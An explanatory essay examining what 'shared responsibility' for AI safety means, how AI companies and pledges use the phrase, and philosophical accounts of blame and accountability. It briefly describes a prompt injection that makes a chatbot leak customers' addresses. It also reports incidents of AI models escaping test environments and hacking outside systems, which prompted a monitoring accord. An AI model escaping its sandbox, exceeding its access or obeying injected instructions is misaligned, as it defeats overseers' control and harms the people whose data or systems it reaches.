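# Calling AI safety a shared responsibility, and who answers when AI systems fail

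## What it means to call AI safety a shared responsibility

AI companies often describe AI safety as a "shared responsibility", meaning that the companies that build AI systems, the businesses that buy them, governments, researchers and the public all share the job of preventing harm. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls safety "a shared responsibility" in its statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*. The statement says that no single organisation can ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work) is safe and good for everyone, and it calls for open collaboration between companies, academics, governments and the public.

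Shared-responsibility rhetoric is a convenient label for all language of this sort, whether or not the speaker goes on to say who must do what. Some speakers do. Others stop at the phrase, and then it can mean any of these:

- Many parties can affect how safe AI is. This is a claim about causes, true or false regardless of anyone's duties.
- Many parties have a duty to make AI safe. Philosophers call this forward-looking responsibility: a duty to bring something about or to prevent it.
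- Many parties are to blame when AI does harm. This is backward-looking responsibility: being the proper target of blame, or of a demand for repair, after the harm has occurred.

In everyday speech, "responsibility" can mean either duty or blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the question "What is a person responsible for?" The question is about fault when something has gone wrong, but in ordinary circumstances it is about duties, such as a parent's duty to care for a child or an employee's duty to do the job.

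OpenAI's sentence is mostly about safety as a cause and a duty. The company put it under a principle about "advancing safety", followed it with a list of what it does for that cause, and wrote nothing there about who pays or apologises after a failure. The phrase appears once more on the page, in a passage on social disruption that is also about future work, where OpenAI expects many solutions to need "complex coordination and shared responsibility". We can't tell from the wording whether OpenAI also wants the phrase to soften blame.

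### A chatbot and everyone behind it

Suppose a firm trains a language model. A furniture retailer pays to use the model in its website's customer-service chatbot, and connects the chatbot to its order records so that it can answer questions about deliveries. The firm that trained the model is the developer. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that puts a model into a product or service. The customer who types in a question is the user. Real cases usually involve more companies, including a cloud company that rents out the computers and perhaps a contractor that writes the chatbot software.

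Suppose someone tricks a company's chatbot into ignoring its instructions (a "prompt injection") and it reveals other customers' addresses. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) covers a nearly identical case. It was published by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS. CoSAI holds the model's developer accountable for the model's weakness to such tricks and for documenting it. The cloud company has to keep each client's systems separate from other clients'. Whoever wrote the chatbot software should have checked the inputs and restricted what data the chatbot could reach, and the deploying organisation should have decided which data was sensitive and had a plan for leaks. If nobody has settled these duties in advance, CoSAI expects the developer to blame the configuration, the cloud company to blame its client, and the software team to blame the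 limits of the model.

All of these parties helped to cause the leak, at least on a broad view of causes. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) takes such a view, counting as a cause anything that was a necessary element in a set of conditions that were together enough to produce the outcome. The developer counts because a model that resisted the trick would not have leaked the addresses. The retailer counts because a chatbot with no access to addresses can't reveal them. Even an innocent customer counts if their ordinary question about a late sofa set off the leak, because there would have been no leak without it.

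According to Porter and colleagues, a party deserves blame only if it caused the outcome, acted voluntarily, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a duty or standard of care that others could fairly expect of it. The customer with the late sofa foresaw nothing and broke no duty. A retailer that gave the chatbot far more data than it needed seems much more blameworthy. Whether the developer is to blame depends on what it knew about the weakness and whether it told the retailer. So many parties can affect an outcome without all of them being to blame. Deciding which of them are requires facts about what each party knew and what duties it had.

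Having a duty isn't enough to make someone blameworthy either, though official texts are sometimes written as if it were. Porter and colleagues cite a UNESCO recommendation that liability for AI decisions should "always" be attributable to people according to their role in the system's life cycle. They object to "always" because harm can come from unexpected behaviour even when everyone in the chain has done their job properly.

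Those responsible for an AI system often don't know enough about its risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) discusses businesses that must answer to a regulator for AI they bought from others. Such a business may not know about a risk that arises only when several suppliers' components interact. The paper proposes keeping the business primarily responsible while also giving suppliers a share of the responsibility that reflects their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm.

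### Sharing a duty without sharing it equally

In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) argued that people can share responsibility for a harm without sharing blame for it. Her example was sweatshops. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, who dealt with a Philippine exporter. The exporter hired a contractor, who used many smaller factories, some of which sent work out to people's homes. A shopper who buys the clothes has mistreated nobody, but Young argued that the shopper still has a duty to join with others in changing the system, because such purchases help to keep it going.

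Companies that borrow the phrase tend to leave out two of Young's qualifications. The first is that those with more power over the outcome bear more responsibility. The second is that the shared duty does not replace ordinary liability, so a factory manager who hires thugs to beat workers is still guilty of a crime. Young also noted that another philosopher, Larry May, had used "shared responsibility" mainly for harms that a group has already done, so even in philosophy the phrase can refer to either past harms or future duties.

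Her account leaves open how much each party owes, as she admitted. Her later work offers criteria: a party's power, its privilege, its interest in change and its ability to act with others. Guljar (2026), in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, uses these criteria to answer critics on this point, but they are still hard to turn into a list of tasks.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts, conducted in three anonymous rounds so that they could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts rated how responsible different groups are for addressing the risks of AI, on a scale from 1 to 5. They mostly gave a 4 or 5 to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and a 2 or 3 to members of the public affected by AI. The scores blend obligation, capability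 and causal influence, so we can't tell from a 5 whether an expert thought that developers ought to act, are able to act or cause the harm. Even so, the scores strongly suggest that the experts did not consider responsibility equally shared.

### Accountability and liability

A duty can exist without anyone able to enforce it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article on European government, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens argues that the possibility of consequences, even if none follow, separates being held to account from merely providing information.

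OpenAI lists among its safety activities making its thinking on model behaviour "transparent and accountable" through the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Publishing the document makes that thinking transparent, but not accountable in Bovens's sense. OpenAI also invites comments on future versions. Bovens would class this as participation, not accountability, because comments feed into a decision beforehand and give nobody the power to judge it afterwards.

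That may be slightly harsh, since Bovens does count the press as an informal forum and bad publicity as a consequence. When OpenAI's page was new, Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Miles Brundage, who had led policy work at the company, objected to its account of how it released an earlier model, GPT-2. This was a kind of public judgement, but how far it counts as accountability depends on whether OpenAI felt any obligation to reply.

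Liability is narrower. It is a legal duty to compensate for a harm or suffer a penalty for it. Porter and colleagues explain that in the common law of negligence, the injured person must show that the other side owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the harm. Other rules do not require carelessness. Strict product liability applies to defective products, and *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers. A company can therefore be liable without deserving much blame. It can also be accountable without being liable, as when a legislature summons its chief executive but the company owes no one money.

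Blame, accountability and duty affect each other in practice, and not always helpfully. *Varieties of responsibility*, a paper on innovators, warns that blaming them for product failures makes them less willing to learn from defects and take on duties for the future. In Bovens's view, by contrast, people who expect a forum to judge them adjust their conduct in advance.

### Four questions to ask

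Most statements about sharing responsibility become clearer under four questions, which adapt a similar set that Bovens uses for public bodies:

1. Who is "we"?
2. What duty does each party get?
3. To whom does each party answer?
4. What follows if a party does not do its duty?

In OpenAI's sentence, "we" covers industry, academia, government and the public, which is almost everyone. The only duty is open collaboration, and it is the same for a government ministry as for a member of the public. The sentence leaves the other two questions unanswered. The goal is also extremely broad, and Porter and colleagues warn that the more generally one describes an outcome, such as the "safety" of a system, the harder it becomes to find the particular people responsible for it.

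The list that follows the sentence is more specific. OpenAI writes that it publishes safety research, funds outside work, supports government testing institutes in the United States and Britain, and makes voluntary commitments before laws require them. Outsiders can check some of this. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a commentary that criticizes much of the rest of the page, calls this part "excellent". The list is decent, but it covers only OpenAI, and its commitments are voluntary. Nobody expects a statement of principles to include penalties, but it would be a mistake to read this one as if it did.

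Microsoft's "shared responsibility model" for customers who use AI makes the parties and their duties fairly clear. It divides the work into three layers (the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use the application) and generally gives the security duties in each layer to whoever performs the tasks there. Customers take on the least responsibility when they buy a finished product and far more when they build a custom model. But Microsoft names no forum to which the parties must answer, and the consequences it lists for leaving a gap, such as preventable attacks and slow recovery, are risks rather than sanctions.

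An invented sentence for the furniture retailer's chatbot shows what a full set of answers looks like:

> Safety is a shared responsibility. The developer must test each new version of the model for leaks of personal data and tell the retailer about any weakness within two days. The retailer must prevent the chatbot from accessing payment records and switch the chatbot off within an hour of a confirmed leak. Customers may report strange answers but have no duties. The data-protection regulator can question either company and fine it for failing in these duties.

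The sentence is awkward, which is hard to avoid when it has to be this specific. It opens with the same claim as OpenAI's, but it replaces "we" with a short list of parties and gives each company a duty that matches something it controls. Only the developer can change the model, and only the retailer decides which records the chatbot can reach. After a leak, the regulator would know what to ask and whom to fine. This is close to CoSAI's principle that there should be "exactly one accountable party per activity".

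Even this sentence doesn't fully settle who answers for a leak. One could happen even if both companies did everything on the list, causing harm without any breach of these duties. A customer whose address got out could still sue, because two companies can't sign away a stranger's legal claim by dividing tasks between themselves. A court would apply its own rules for dividing any damages.

Companies and others who call AI safety a shared responsibility usually don't give such detail, and people disagree about the effect of this language. Some think it spreads blame so widely that nobody answers for a failure. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises a similar worry, that responsibility for autonomous AI may become too diffuse to be effective. Others think the language describes the task correctly, because no company controls what its rivals build, what its customers do with a model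 or what governments require. A third group thinks the wording matters much less than either side believes, because courts assign liability whatever companies say.

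## How AI companies use the language in statements and pledges

Companies describe AI safety as a joint task in several kinds of text, and they answer the four questions more fully in some than in others. A statement of principles commits a company to very little, while a usage policy is part of its contract with customers. The pledges that companies have signed at the White House and at summits fall between these two, because they are voluntary but reporters and officials can compare them with what the companies do next.

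### Statements by single companies

OpenAI's safety page from March 2025 lists five principles. In four of them, "we" means the company, which treats safety as a science, stacks several safeguards, looks for safety methods that improve as models do, and tries to keep humans in control. Only the fifth, "community effort", describes responsibility for safety as "a collective effort". Quoting only that sentence leaves out the fairly definite work that OpenAI takes on elsewhere on the page. The company writes that it tests models before and after release, and that its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks, sets criteria for releasing them. If a model is too risky, OpenAI may restrict it to trusted users, or withhold it and release only tools that the model helped to develop.

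OpenAI lists eight actions under the community principle. Besides publishing research and funding outside work, it gives other researchers tests for measuring what advanced models can do. It "works in public", meaning it shares what it learns from running AI on a large scale, and it proposes "common sense rules of the road" to policymakers. Nearly all of these actions help other people do their part. Only the promise to make voluntary commitments concerns what OpenAI itself may build or release. This is a sensible interpretation of "community effort", but it makes the principle a poor guide to OpenAI's own obligations.

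Google, which owns DeepMind, used similar language in *Why We Focus on AI* (2023), calling responsible AI "a collective effort" of researchers, developers, users, governments, regulators and citizens. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) quotes this passage and many others from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including some from a paper on AI governance that Google published in 2019, well before ChatGPT. In that paper, Google asked governments and civil society for "concrete, context-specific guidance", but added that "ultimately it is companies and developers who are at the frontline of defense", accepting a larger share of the responsibility than it gave the others. Google also wrote that some uses of AI could change society so much that leaving the decision to companies "would be undemocratic". It would be odd to call this an evasion, since most critics of the industry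 would say the same.

The 2019 paper also covers liability, which most statements of principle leave out. Google urged governments to be cautious about new liability rules, because the wrong ones might "place unfair blame, stifle innovation, or even reduce safety". It wanted changes only after thorough research showed that existing contract and tort law had failed. This position is convenient for a company that would otherwise face new kinds of claims, but it does make clear that Google thinks existing law should determine what follows a harm.

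Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in *How Do We Best Govern AI?* (2023) that guardrails for AI need a broadly shared sense of responsibility, and that society should not leave them to technology companies alone. He also insisted that the people who design and operate machines remain accountable to everyone else. Like OpenAI's "we", "everyone else" is too broad to be a forum in Bovens's sense.

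Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has written that "we can't do this work alone" and invited researchers, policy experts and other companies to join in. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the page for a programme announced on 7 April 2026, uses a much narrower "we". Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), from June, calls the programme "our collaborative effort to secure the world's most important software". Anthropic had given roughly 50 organisations access to an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, which they used to scan their own code for weaknesses. They found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations.

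The division of labour here is fairly clear. Anthropic supplies the model, and the partners look for flaws in software they control. Outsiders can count the flaws found, but that count doesn't show how many were repaired. Anthropic also decides who takes part, since new partners have to meet its conditions. In October it moved existing members into one tier of a larger programme, to which security teams apply for access to its most capable models. By then the joint effort looked much like a system for vetting customers. That may well be the right way to handle a tool that attackers could also use, but power within it is very unequal.

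### Rules for customers and users

Companies assign duties to other people most directly in their usage policies. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy sets out what users must not do, and De and colleagues read it as shifting part of the burden of safety to those users. Social scientists call it responsibilization when a state or company moves a duty to individuals or other parties by describing it as theirs.

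The label fits some rules better than others. A ban on using a chatbot to write scam emails shifts no responsibility to users, because scammers already had a duty not to defraud people. A rule that made users check every answer for dangerous mistakes would shift some, since the developer is usually better placed to reduce those mistakes. De and colleagues also cite Google's concern that users might "place more faith in its correctness than is warranted", and count this as responsibility that extends to users. The quote fits at least as well with a designer's duty to build products that don't invite too much trust.

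In its October 2025 usage policies, OpenAI calls responsible use "a shared priority" and warns that people who break the rules may lose access. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asks users to act safely and responsibly and to obey the law. These policies answer all four questions for the customer. The customer has specific duties, the company judges whether the customer has kept them, and the penalty is a closed account. Companies also publish reports on accounts they have banned. Their statements of principle set out no comparable duties, judge or penalty for the companies themselves.

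Meta is in a different position because it has let people download its Llama models and run them on their own computers, where closing an account achieves little. The licence for Llama 3 (2024) makes the user "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness" of using the model. The user must also cover Meta's costs if a third party sues over that use. Meta put the risk on the user in this clause, without appealing to collective effort. Courts would have to decide how much the clause protects Meta against claims from injured people who never agreed to the licence.

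### Earlier pledges

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first big joint pledge in July 2023, a set of voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, share information about risks, protect their models from theft and help people recognise AI-generated content. The wording around the pledge put responsibility on the companies. According to the White House text in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, the president and vice president had met four chief executives that May "to underscore their responsibility".

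The pledge listed a few parties and a set of tasks, but the reporters O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

In March 2024, the investment firm SV Angel published an open letter called *Build AI for a Better Future*, whose signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. They called it "our collective responsibility" to make choices that maximise the benefits of AI and reduce its risks. Everyone had a role, they wrote, including people who use AI to learn and people who merely share their hopes and concerns about it. The letter is a clear example of shared-responsibility rhetoric, since the signatories gave the duty to all of humanity without saying who would judge whether it was met or what would follow if it was not.

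The letter was only part of these companies' position, since all four had signed the more specific White House commitments the year before. But it is hard to see what the letter required any of them to do differently.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced another set of commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists three outcomes that companies are expected to achieve: managing the risks of their most advanced models, being accountable for developing them safely, and being open with outsiders about how they do it. Sixteen companies signed, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

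The Seoul text goes further than the 2023 pledge in two ways. Each company promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Each also promised to assign internal roles and resources for safety. The promise to hold back a model is serious because keeping it could cost a great deal of money, but the company itself sets the threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it.

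### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They argued that society may need more time as AI systems take over more of AI research, but that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarizes their reasoning as the view that nobody can slow down alone. The case for treating safety as a shared task depends heavily on whether that is true.

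The statement's request is more modest than its title might suggest. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi strongly endorses the request and describes it as preparing for later coordination without calling for a change of pace now.

On the first day, 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list made that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). A day later the number had passed 1,200 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic.

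The answers to the four questions are unusual here. The signatories work for the companies, but their request places a duty only on the US government. They promise nothing about their own work, and their signatures bind no company. If the argument about competition is right, this makes sense, because one company's promise to slow down would achieve little. Even so, some signatories have more say over the pace of AI development than almost anyone else. Amodei could have added a sentence about what Anthropic would do once the tools existed.

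### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of Musk's SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, were not among the signatories. "Super intelligence" in the title is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

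The timing was no accident, or at least the content wasn't. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects part of the text to a run of incidents in which models under test at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had got out of their test environments. He describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The risks to watch for include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems in ways nobody intended.
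2. **An internal team.** This team checks that the controls and monitoring work, and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A committee of the board.** Independent directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company fixes the problems.

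This pledge is more specific than any earlier joint pledge about who does what inside a company. Its "we" refers to six firms, and it gives no duties to customers, users, academics or the public. In that respect it is almost the opposite of the SV Angel letter. The internal team and the board committee must both make sure that someone repairs a fault, but in Mascellino's account no layer includes a named party responsible for the repair itself. CoSAI's principle of one accountable party per activity would require one.

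The Accord also creates real accountability, but only within the company. A board committee can question executives and the board can dismiss them, so the committee meets Bovens's definition of a forum. Its members are independent of the managers, but they are still directors of the company, and nobody outside the company can make them act.

The Accord's design resembles how large American companies check their accounts, with managers, internal auditors, an outside firm and a board committee each playing a part. In accounting, though, the law requires the outside audit, a public body inspects the auditors, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The Accord has none of these safeguards and, as Mascellino reports, creates no new regulatory requirements, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the agreement "morally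 binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start". By contrast, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. The companies did take on duties, but nothing in the four layers commits them to accept blame or pay for repairs if the controls fail.

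In October the leaders of the government's new AI task force came closer to a threat, telling companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", nor would late reporting or inadequate repairs. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force would build a system for companies to report hacks and other problems, and would run a working group on the Accord. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, which makes the warning hard to interpret. A body that receives reports and summons executives could become a forum in Bovens's sense, but the task force did not say what it would do to a company that ignored the warning.

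The Accord itself had no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the task force agreed some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company must form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance. All of this remains voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

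The order of the dates is a little awkward, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has any standards for the auditor to apply. A Chinese report, IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), adds that the "key areas" the controls should monitor are still not fully defined. An auditor can test a model without that definition, but can't easily tell a company that it has failed. The deadlines are still an improvement, because on 1 January anyone can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, which nobody could do with the 2023 commitments.

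The table puts the four questions to the main texts.

| Text | Who is "we"? | What duties? | Who judges? | What follows a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies | Test before release, share information on risks, protect models | Nobody named | Nothing named |
| SV Angel letter, March 2024 | Everyone | Make good choices about AI | Nobody named | Nothing named |
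| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies | Publish risk limits and assign roles | Each company, with some openness to outsiders | The company holds the model back |
| OpenAI's "community effort", March 2025 | Industry, academia, government and the public | Open collaboration | Nobody named | Nothing named |
| Usage policies | Customers and users | Avoid the banned uses | The company | A closed account |
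| Anthropic's Project Glasswing, April 2026 | Anthropic and the partners it admits | Anthropic supplies a model, partners scan their code | Anthropic decides who may join | No access for those who don't meet its conditions |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | None for them; a request to the US government | Nobody named | Nothing named |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Four layers of control | An outside auditor and the company's own board | Nothing named |

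### A study of 75 company documents

A table like this depends on which texts its compiler picks. De and colleagues tried to collect theirs more systematically for a paper at CHI 2026, a large conference on how people use computers. They searched the websites of three companies with popular chatbots (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) for seven words (harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation), took the top 25 results, and finished collecting in July 2025. Their 75 documents include 38 updates, such as blog posts about new policies, 28 opinion pieces, and 9 help pages or research.

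They used critical discourse analysis, which examines how language gives some people authority and makes certain arrangements seem normal. The first author drafted labels for passages, such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations", and revised them with the second author. Both then tried the labels on further documents before the first author applied them to all the documents. The team then compared the labelled passages across companies, looking at what the companies left out as well as what they wrote.

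De and colleagues' main finding was that companies described safety as a duty shared by firms, users, governments and civil society, but left it unclear who would face consequences when AI did harm. Companies also favoured internal committees and light regulation, and presented themselves as the natural guardians of safety. They often compared AI to nuclear power or aviation.

The companies also described safety as work that never ends, because nobody can foresee everything a model will do or how people will use it. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". De and colleagues think such language gives companies leeway when something fails. They have a point, since blame usually requires that someone could have foreseen the harm. But a company that has announced that surprises will happen can't easily claim it had no reason to prepare for them.

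The study's main finding, that accountability is vague, holds for texts aimed at the general public but might not hold for contracts and technical guides. The researchers considered including Microsoft but left it out because most of its documents addressed other businesses. Yet companies tend to divide up tasks most precisely in documents for business customers, as Microsoft does in its shared-responsibility model. The search terms also included "responsibility", so the sample can't be used to measure how common the word is in what companies publish. Finally, the total of 75 is exactly three times 25, although the researchers say they removed duplicates, broken pages and irrelevant material. Either there was nothing to remove or they replaced what they removed, and they don't explain which.

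Some of De and colleagues' readings are harsher than the quotations support. Their example of resistance to regulation is a passage in which Anthropic asks for rules to be "as surgical as possible". But in the same passage, Anthropic refers to "regulation that's needed to prevent risks" and worries that badly designed rules would discredit such regulation. They also report that Anthropic urged governments to act promptly, and that companies described enforceable transparency rules as necessary for accountability. A company can want regulation and still want it to be light. It is fair to ask whether the regulation Anthropic wants would be strong enough, but the passage isn't enough to tell.

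The researchers describe their readings as interpretive and not generalisable. They also read only public documents, which matters most for questions about motive. A company could have written OpenAI's sentence about shared responsibility either to spread blame in advance or because it sincerely wanted help. Evidence of motive has to come from sources other than the safety page, such as internal records or a company's behaviour when keeping a promise becomes expensive. For example, Basu recounts that on the day the six companies signed the Accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

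On the first day, 267 people signed *Pacing the Frontier* anonymously. They could hardly have done so to improve their own reputations, though they may have hoped to improve their employers'.

The effect of the language is just as hard to judge from the text alone. The phrase "shared responsibility" on a company's website may lead readers to blame the company less after an accident, or it may irritate them and lead them to blame the company more, or they may not notice it. De and colleagues recommend surveys and controlled experiments to find out how audiences respond.

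## The case that shared responsibility leaves nobody answerable

Critics of the phrase "shared responsibility" mostly accept that many parties affect the safety of an AI system. They worry that after a failure, each party can truthfully blame the others. Political theorists studied this problem in governments long before it arose at AI companies, and in their account, it can leave nobody answerable even if everyone acts in good faith.

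### The problem of many hands

When many officials contribute to a policy in many different ways, it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980).

One of the two usual responses that Thompson rejected is to blame the person at the top, who may have had no chance of preventing the harm. Leaders often accept this blame readily. Thompson observed in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) that a leader who publicly "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and the search for anyone else at fault often ends there.

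The other response is to blame everyone, or to blame only the organisation. Blaming everyone makes an engineer who argued against a release as guilty as the manager who overruled her, while blaming only the organisation makes both innocent. Thompson thought this was unfair and bad for incentives, since people have less reason to be careful if care doesn't affect how others judge them.

He preferred to judge each person separately. Like Porter and colleagues, he asked whether each person had helped to cause the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. The main difficulty is deciding which excuses to accept. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) argued that executives can't plead ignorance just because they did not foresee a particular subordinate's mistake. That excuse fails if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for example because staff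 had strong incentives to finish quickly. A chief executive who orders a launch in half the usual time should expect someone to skip a test, even if nobody tells her which test.

He was similarly strict about "I had no choice", which usually means an official disliked all the options. Regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they could have made them spend more on safety to match the risk. AI companies often use competition as a similar excuse. Perhaps no company can slow down alone, but that doesn't explain why it couldn't test more thoroughly at its present speed.

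### Three approvals

Suppose a company may release a model if at least two of three people approve: the heads of safety, security and product. All three approve, and the model then leaks thousands of customers' private messages.

Under the usual test of causation, an act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. If any one of the heads of safety, security and product had withheld approval, the other two approvals would still have been enough. By this test no one's approval caused the release, although the company released the model only because people approved it.

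The result seems stranger when compared with a two-to-one vote. If only the heads of safety and security had approved, both approvals would have been essential and would have counted as causes. Once the head of product adds an unnecessary approval, none of the three counts as a cause. A company could therefore protect its managers from blame by collecting more approvals than it needed.

Thompson discusses the everyday form of this excuse: "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." It is more often true in organisations than in private life, because one official can usually replace another. But anyone who accepts the excuse from one official must accept it from all of them, and then nobody is responsible.

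He therefore amends the test so that an act also counts as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other act sufficient to produce the outcome. His wording best fits cases in which one other act was enough by itself. Here it takes two, but the test is easy to adapt. If we set aside any one approval as surplus, each of the remaining two is necessary, so all three managers helped to cause the leak. Porter and colleagues' broad view of causes gives the same answer, because each approval is a necessary part of a pair that was enough.

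That only shows that they can be blamed. How much blame each deserves depends on what they knew and what they could have done. Suppose the head of safety had seen test results that showed the leak, the head of security signed without reading anything, and the head of product relied on a summary from which someone had deleted the results. The head of safety is then the most blameworthy. The head of security's ignorance is no excuse, because it was careless, but the head of product's ignorance may well be a good excuse. This ordinary moral reasoning works fairly well, as long as the company kept records of who saw what.

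### Blaming the company itself

Thompson concedes that even after investigators have blamed every individual as far as they fairly can, the harm may far exceed the sum of the individual faults. For example, a few careless signatures can lead to a catastrophe. One possible reply is that the company itself is responsible for the rest of the harm.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend a version of this reply in *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that an organised group can reach judgements that are not simply those of most of its members. For example, suppose the company changes its rule and releases a model only if the model resists misuse and the monitoring works, and the three managers vote on each question separately.

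| | Does it resist misuse? | Does the monitoring work? | Would this person release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of safety | Yes | No | No |
| Head of security | No | Yes | No |
| Head of product | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the company releases the model, though two of the three managers would have refused if asked directly. The decision can therefore be attributed to the company but not to a majority of its managers. List and Pettit hold that a group is fit to bear responsibility if it faces a morally important choice, can understand what is at stake, and controls which option it takes. A large AI company seems to meet all three requirements.

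Thompson objects to blaming only the company. He is less interested in whether it is a moral agent, since people can fine and condemn it either way. In *Restoring Responsibility*, he wrote that blaming "the organization or the system" is one of the most common ways officials avoid responsibility. An organization's members also have to carry out any reforms, and they suffer many of the consequences of a penalty whether or not they did anything wrong.

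The group reply is a good answer to the problem of many hands within one company, but a much weaker one across several companies, and this is where the critics' case against shared-responsibility rhetoric is strongest. The developer of a chatbot's model, the cloud company and the retailer that deploys it have no common board or vote. "Industry, academia, government and the public" has no chief executive to summon and no money of its own to pay a fine. The same is true of the "collective responsibility" in the SV Angel letter.

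Thompson's own remedy is to appoint overseers before anything goes wrong. They monitor how the organisation makes decisions and change its structure or recommend changes. If they neglect this job, it is clear whom to blame, however many people contributed to the disaster. He notes the irony that this adds more people, though with more precisely defined responsibilities. Overseers need to be independent and well informed, which is hard because the people who know an organisation best tend to have friends in it. The board committees in the White House Accord face this difficulty, since directors get much of their information from the people who run the controls.

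### Four barriers in computing

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum brought the argument into computing in 1996. She described four barriers to accountability: many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applied these barriers to machine learning, in which a computer learns patterns from data.

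The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, is a standard example of the problem of many hands. In the 1980s it gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor investigation of early accidents among the causes. One operator had grown so used to cryptic error messages that she ignored them. Researchers who analysed the case found it hard to blame any single person, but the encyclopedia adds that many of those involved in such cases could have acted differently.

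Machine learning involves even more people. Some define the task and collect the data, others choose and train the model, and others test it, install it and monitor its performance. Many teams start with a model that many people at another company built. A bias in the original data can grow at each later stage. Cooper and colleagues still think people can trace such harms, and they treat the difficulty of doing so as a technical challenge.

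Nissenbaum used "bugs" to mean the habit of treating software errors as natural hazards that nobody could have prevented. This excuse is more plausible for machine learning than for older software, because models work with probabilities and are almost never perfectly accurate. People also blame the computer itself. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because the bullet helps cause the death but has no intent.

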